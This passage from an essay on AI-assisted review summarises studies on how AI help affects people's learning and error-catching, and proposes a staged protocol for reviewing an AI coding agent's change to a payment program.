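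Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested more directly what people need to do themselves. They showed people two meals and asked which had more of a nutrient, such as fat. A simulated AI that was always right gave either an explanation alone, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat", or a recommendation with an explanation. Each person answered three questions on every fact, one before the help, one with it and one afterwards.

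The researchers measured learning as a share of the possible improvement, so someone who went from 50% to 75% correct would score 0.5. The comparison figures come from facts on which people had no AI help and saw only whether their answer was right.

| AI help | Learning with it | Learning without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 |
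| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's decisions at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them anything extra. Gajos and Mamykina repeated that experiment with new participants and got the same result. To use the explanation, people had to work out which meal it supported, but if it came with a recommendation, they could ignore it. People who enjoy hard thinking learned more from the explanations than others. The facts were simple and the last question came within minutes, so the experiments are weak evidence about complex professional skills. They do suggest that the evidence-only display that helped fact-checkers might also help reviewers learn.

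### Understanding at the expense of finished work

Keeping up one's understanding takes time that could go into finishing the task. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to build a model with an AI coding agent. The model had to predict which employees would leave, but the data did not record who had left, so the participants had to invent a substitute for that information.

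When the researchers gave an agent the task on its own, it made a mistake that is hard to see. It might, for example, label employees with few meetings as "leaving", then use the number of meetings to predict who would leave. The model looks extremely accurate, but only because the number of meetings already determines the label. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 handed in work with this mistake without noticing it.

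Afterwards the researchers asked people how their own models worked. The seven who understood their models best had completed 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the eleven who understood less. The seven's work was somewhat more valid (62% compared with 51%), but that difference could be due to chance. Four of the seven had broken the task into parts, steered the agent's method and questioned its results. Two designers delegated almost everything and finished all the required parts, but could not answer any of the questions about their models.

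The study was small and participants chose how to work, so it does not prove that understanding caused the delay. They also had only half an hour for a task that the company had given job applicants several days to do. With more time, those who understood their work might have caught up, while the others would still have had a faulty model to repair.

### A first judgment before the AI's

If reviewers record a judgment before they see the AI's, they can compare the two. They also have to recall what they know, which should help them remember it.

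Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people recruited online. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a pictured meal. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, which had them answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to see it.

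When the AI system was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the three designs and 49% for people without AI. The 27% is an average across the three designs, which did not differ significantly, so it is not a precise estimate for answering first. Across all the meals, people were right about 57% of the time whether they saw the suggestion immediately or used one of the designs, compared with 42% for people without AI.

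People found these designs more complex than seeing the suggestion straight away, but said they would be only slightly less willing to use them. Those who liked and trusted their system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. An organisation that chooses a review tool by asking reviewers which they prefer may therefore pick the one that leads them to miss the most mistakes.

Making a first judgment does not help if the reviewer drops it as soon as the AI disagrees, as many people did in the Spanish experiment with witness statements. A reviewer in a hurry can also enter anything to unlock the help, as a pupil can with a tutor that requires an attempt. Gajos and Mamykina also found that answering first did not help people learn new facts. It may still preserve knowledge that reviewers already have, but none of these experiments tested that.

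### Regular unaided cases

Reviewers can also handle some cases without AI. They then have to search for errors as well as judge them, practice that an assistant normally takes away. Spreading these cases over the year should help more than a single refresher course, because each one makes reviewers recall knowledge that has begun to fade. The organisation can also see from their results whether they could still manage without the assistant.

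The Polish study suggests that unaided practice alone may not be enough to maintain skill. After AI was introduced, doctors still performed 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without it, which is far more unaided practice than most organisations would plan. If AI did cause the fall in detection, those cases did not prevent it. One possible reason is that doctors who miss an adenoma usually don't find out, so practice may preserve bad search habits. Researchers have not yet compared reviewers who do different numbers of unaided cases, so there is no good basis for setting the share at one in ten or one in a hundred.

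Unaided work on real cases can also do harm. In the Chinese hospital experiment, trainees without AI made about eight more mistakes per 100 scans than trainees who had it only during the scans. If one scan in ten had no AI help, this would add about 0.8 mistakes per 100 scans overall. A hospital could avoid most of this harm by having the AI system check the unaided cases before anyone acts on the diagnosis. Practicing on old cases with known outcomes is safer still, and reviewers can find out immediately what they missed.

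### Planted errors with feedback

Airport security services add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tell screeners whether they caught them. An organisation can likewise plant errors in AI outputs and tell reviewers whether they caught them. Reviewers then see errors more often, which should keep them looking, and the feedback teaches them what they overlook. The organisation can also use the share of planted errors they miss to estimate how many real errors get through.

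As in the visual search experiments, reviewers may improve mainly at finding the kinds of error they often see, so it matters which kinds an organisation plants. Ma and colleagues also gave their participants a flawed analysis to review without AI. About 70% noticed that it wrongly left out employees who did not use the software under study. But the analysis also included correlations of around −0.005, which is practically zero, followed by an explanation of what a negative correlation would mean. Nobody noticed that there was no relationship to explain. In general, people caught flaws they could see in the text but missed those that required comparing a claim with the numbers behind it.

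If a company tests its reviewers by planting only obvious flaws, they may score well and still miss the dangerous ones. It is better to plant errors that earlier reviewers missed. Feedback should also explain each error, because explanations helped students learn from erroneous examples.

Planted errors can also fail because reviewers learn to recognise their style or relax after finding one. Someone has to remove each planted error before the output is used, and a forgotten one could cause the harm that review is meant to prevent.

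### The case against withholding analysis

All three limits deny reviewers help they could have used, and other people may be harmed as a result. If a tutor refuses to give a pupil the answer to a practice problem, the pupil can see it tomorrow and nobody else suffers. But a reviewer without a useful analysis may approve a program that charges customers twice or a report that misses a tumour, and the people harmed gain nothing from the reviewer's practice.

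Deferring to an AI system can also be the right choice when it is more accurate than the person using it. In He and colleagues' first experiment, a trainee who copied every AI diagnosis would have been right 83% of the time, which was higher than the average accuracy of any of the four groups. On those figures, asking trainees to think for themselves led to more wrong diagnoses than copying the AI would have.

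Review adds value only where people's mistakes differ from the AI system's, and it improves accuracy only when reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. We can count the corrections and the new errors from the figures for the trainees who had AI during the scans.

| Per 100 scans | AI during the scans only | AI in the workshop too |
|---|---|---|
| AI diagnosis right | 83 | 83 |
| Wrong AI diagnoses that trainees corrected | 11 | 11 |
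| Right AI diagnoses that trainees changed | 19 | 13 |
| Final diagnosis right | 75 | 81 |

The trainees corrected about two thirds of the AI's errors but still lowered accuracy, because the AI was usually right and they changed too many of its correct answers. Training with AI helped mainly by making them less likely to change correct answers.

The hospital could get much more from the same judgments if it treated a trainee's disagreement with the AI as a reason to look again. Trainees with AI in both stages disagreed with it on about 24 scans in 100. If an expert examined those 24 and was always right, 94 of the 100 final diagnoses would be correct. Real experts make mistakes, so the true gain would be smaller. But the calculation shows that reviewers can be less accurate than an AI system and still be valuable, as long as they notice some of its errors.

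Reviewers lose this value if they come to make the same errors as the AI system, for example because they learned everything from it. He and colleagues measured how much trainees shared one another's mistakes, though not how much they shared the AI's. They compared how often a majority of three trainees would be right with how often it would be right if the trainees' errors were unrelated. Shared errors lowered the majority's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points among trainees who never had AI, 6.4 among those who had it only in the workshop, and 2.3 among those who had it only during the scans. AI help therefore doesn't always make people think alike, but an organisation that trains all its reviewers on the same AI examples may get less from a second opinion.

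This reply justifies keeping independent reviewers, but not every way of withholding help from them. In live work, it is safer to delay showing reviewers the assistant's analysis than to withhold it entirely, because they need to hear about any real danger it finds before they approve the output. If experts repeatedly find that the AI was right when reviewers disagreed with it, the organisation has little reason to keep asking for first judgments on that kind of case.

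### A protocol for reviewing a code change

Suppose an online shop's AI coding agent changes the payment program to resend a request if the payment company does not answer within five seconds. The agent also writes a test in which the company ignores the first request and accepts the second, and the program passes.

The change contains a serious error. If the payment company took the money the first time but its reply got lost, the second request charges the customer again. To prevent this, the program should send the same reference number with both requests so the company can recognise the repeat, but the agent's code creates a new number each time.

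A second AI system, the assistant, has reviewed the change. Its analysis includes the fact that the reference number changes between requests, but its verdict is that the code is safe. The shop could show the reviewer this analysis in four stages. The times are assumptions for this example.

| What the reviewer does | What they can see | What is withheld | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes down what the change must do and how it could go wrong | The request for the change | The code and the assistant's analysis | 3 |
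| Reads the code, runs a test of their own and records a first verdict | The code and the agent's test as well | The assistant's analysis | 9 |
| Checks the assistant's findings and records a final verdict | The lines it picked out and the evidence for each | The assistant's verdict | 5 |
| Compares the two verdicts | Everything | Nothing | 1 |

In the first stage, the reviewer might write that each customer must pay exactly once, and ask what happens if a payment succeeds but the reply gets lost. This suggests a test that the agent did not write. The reviewer runs it, sees two charges and rejects the change. A reviewer who does not think of lost replies has another chance to catch the problem in the third stage, when the assistant's finding points to the changing reference number. If they had seen the verdict and the successful test at the start, they might have stopped checking.

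The protocol delays useful analysis by about 12 minutes, but the shop's software does not let anyone approve the change until the reviewer has gone through the assistant's findings. If the payment system is down and the shop needs an urgent repair, the reviewer should see everything immediately. When the final verdicts differ, a second developer spends ten minutes on the change.

If verdicts differ on one change in five, the second developer adds an average of two minutes per change, which brings the total to 20 minutes. If a review with all the AI help from the start takes 12 minutes, the protocol adds eight minutes per change. For a team that reviews 30 changes a week, that is four hours. If the team uses the protocol only for the six changes that affect payments or personal data, the extra time falls to 48 minutes a week.

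Once a week, the reviewer could also spend 12 minutes reviewing an old change without AI. Some of these changes would contain an error that earlier reviewers missed, and the reviewer would see the answer and an explanation right afterwards. This combines unaided practice with planted errors, and no error can reach a customer because the change is no longer in use.

The arrangement takes an hour a week. If an error like the double charge takes 40 hours to fix, catching one extra error every 40 weeks makes up for that time, before counting any benefit to the reviewer's skill. Nobody has tested this combination, so the team should keep the first verdicts and compare them with what later proved true. If reviewers never catch anything in their first verdicts that the assistant would have missed, the nine minutes of unaided reading are worth keeping only as practice, and reviewers can practise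 on old changes with less risk.
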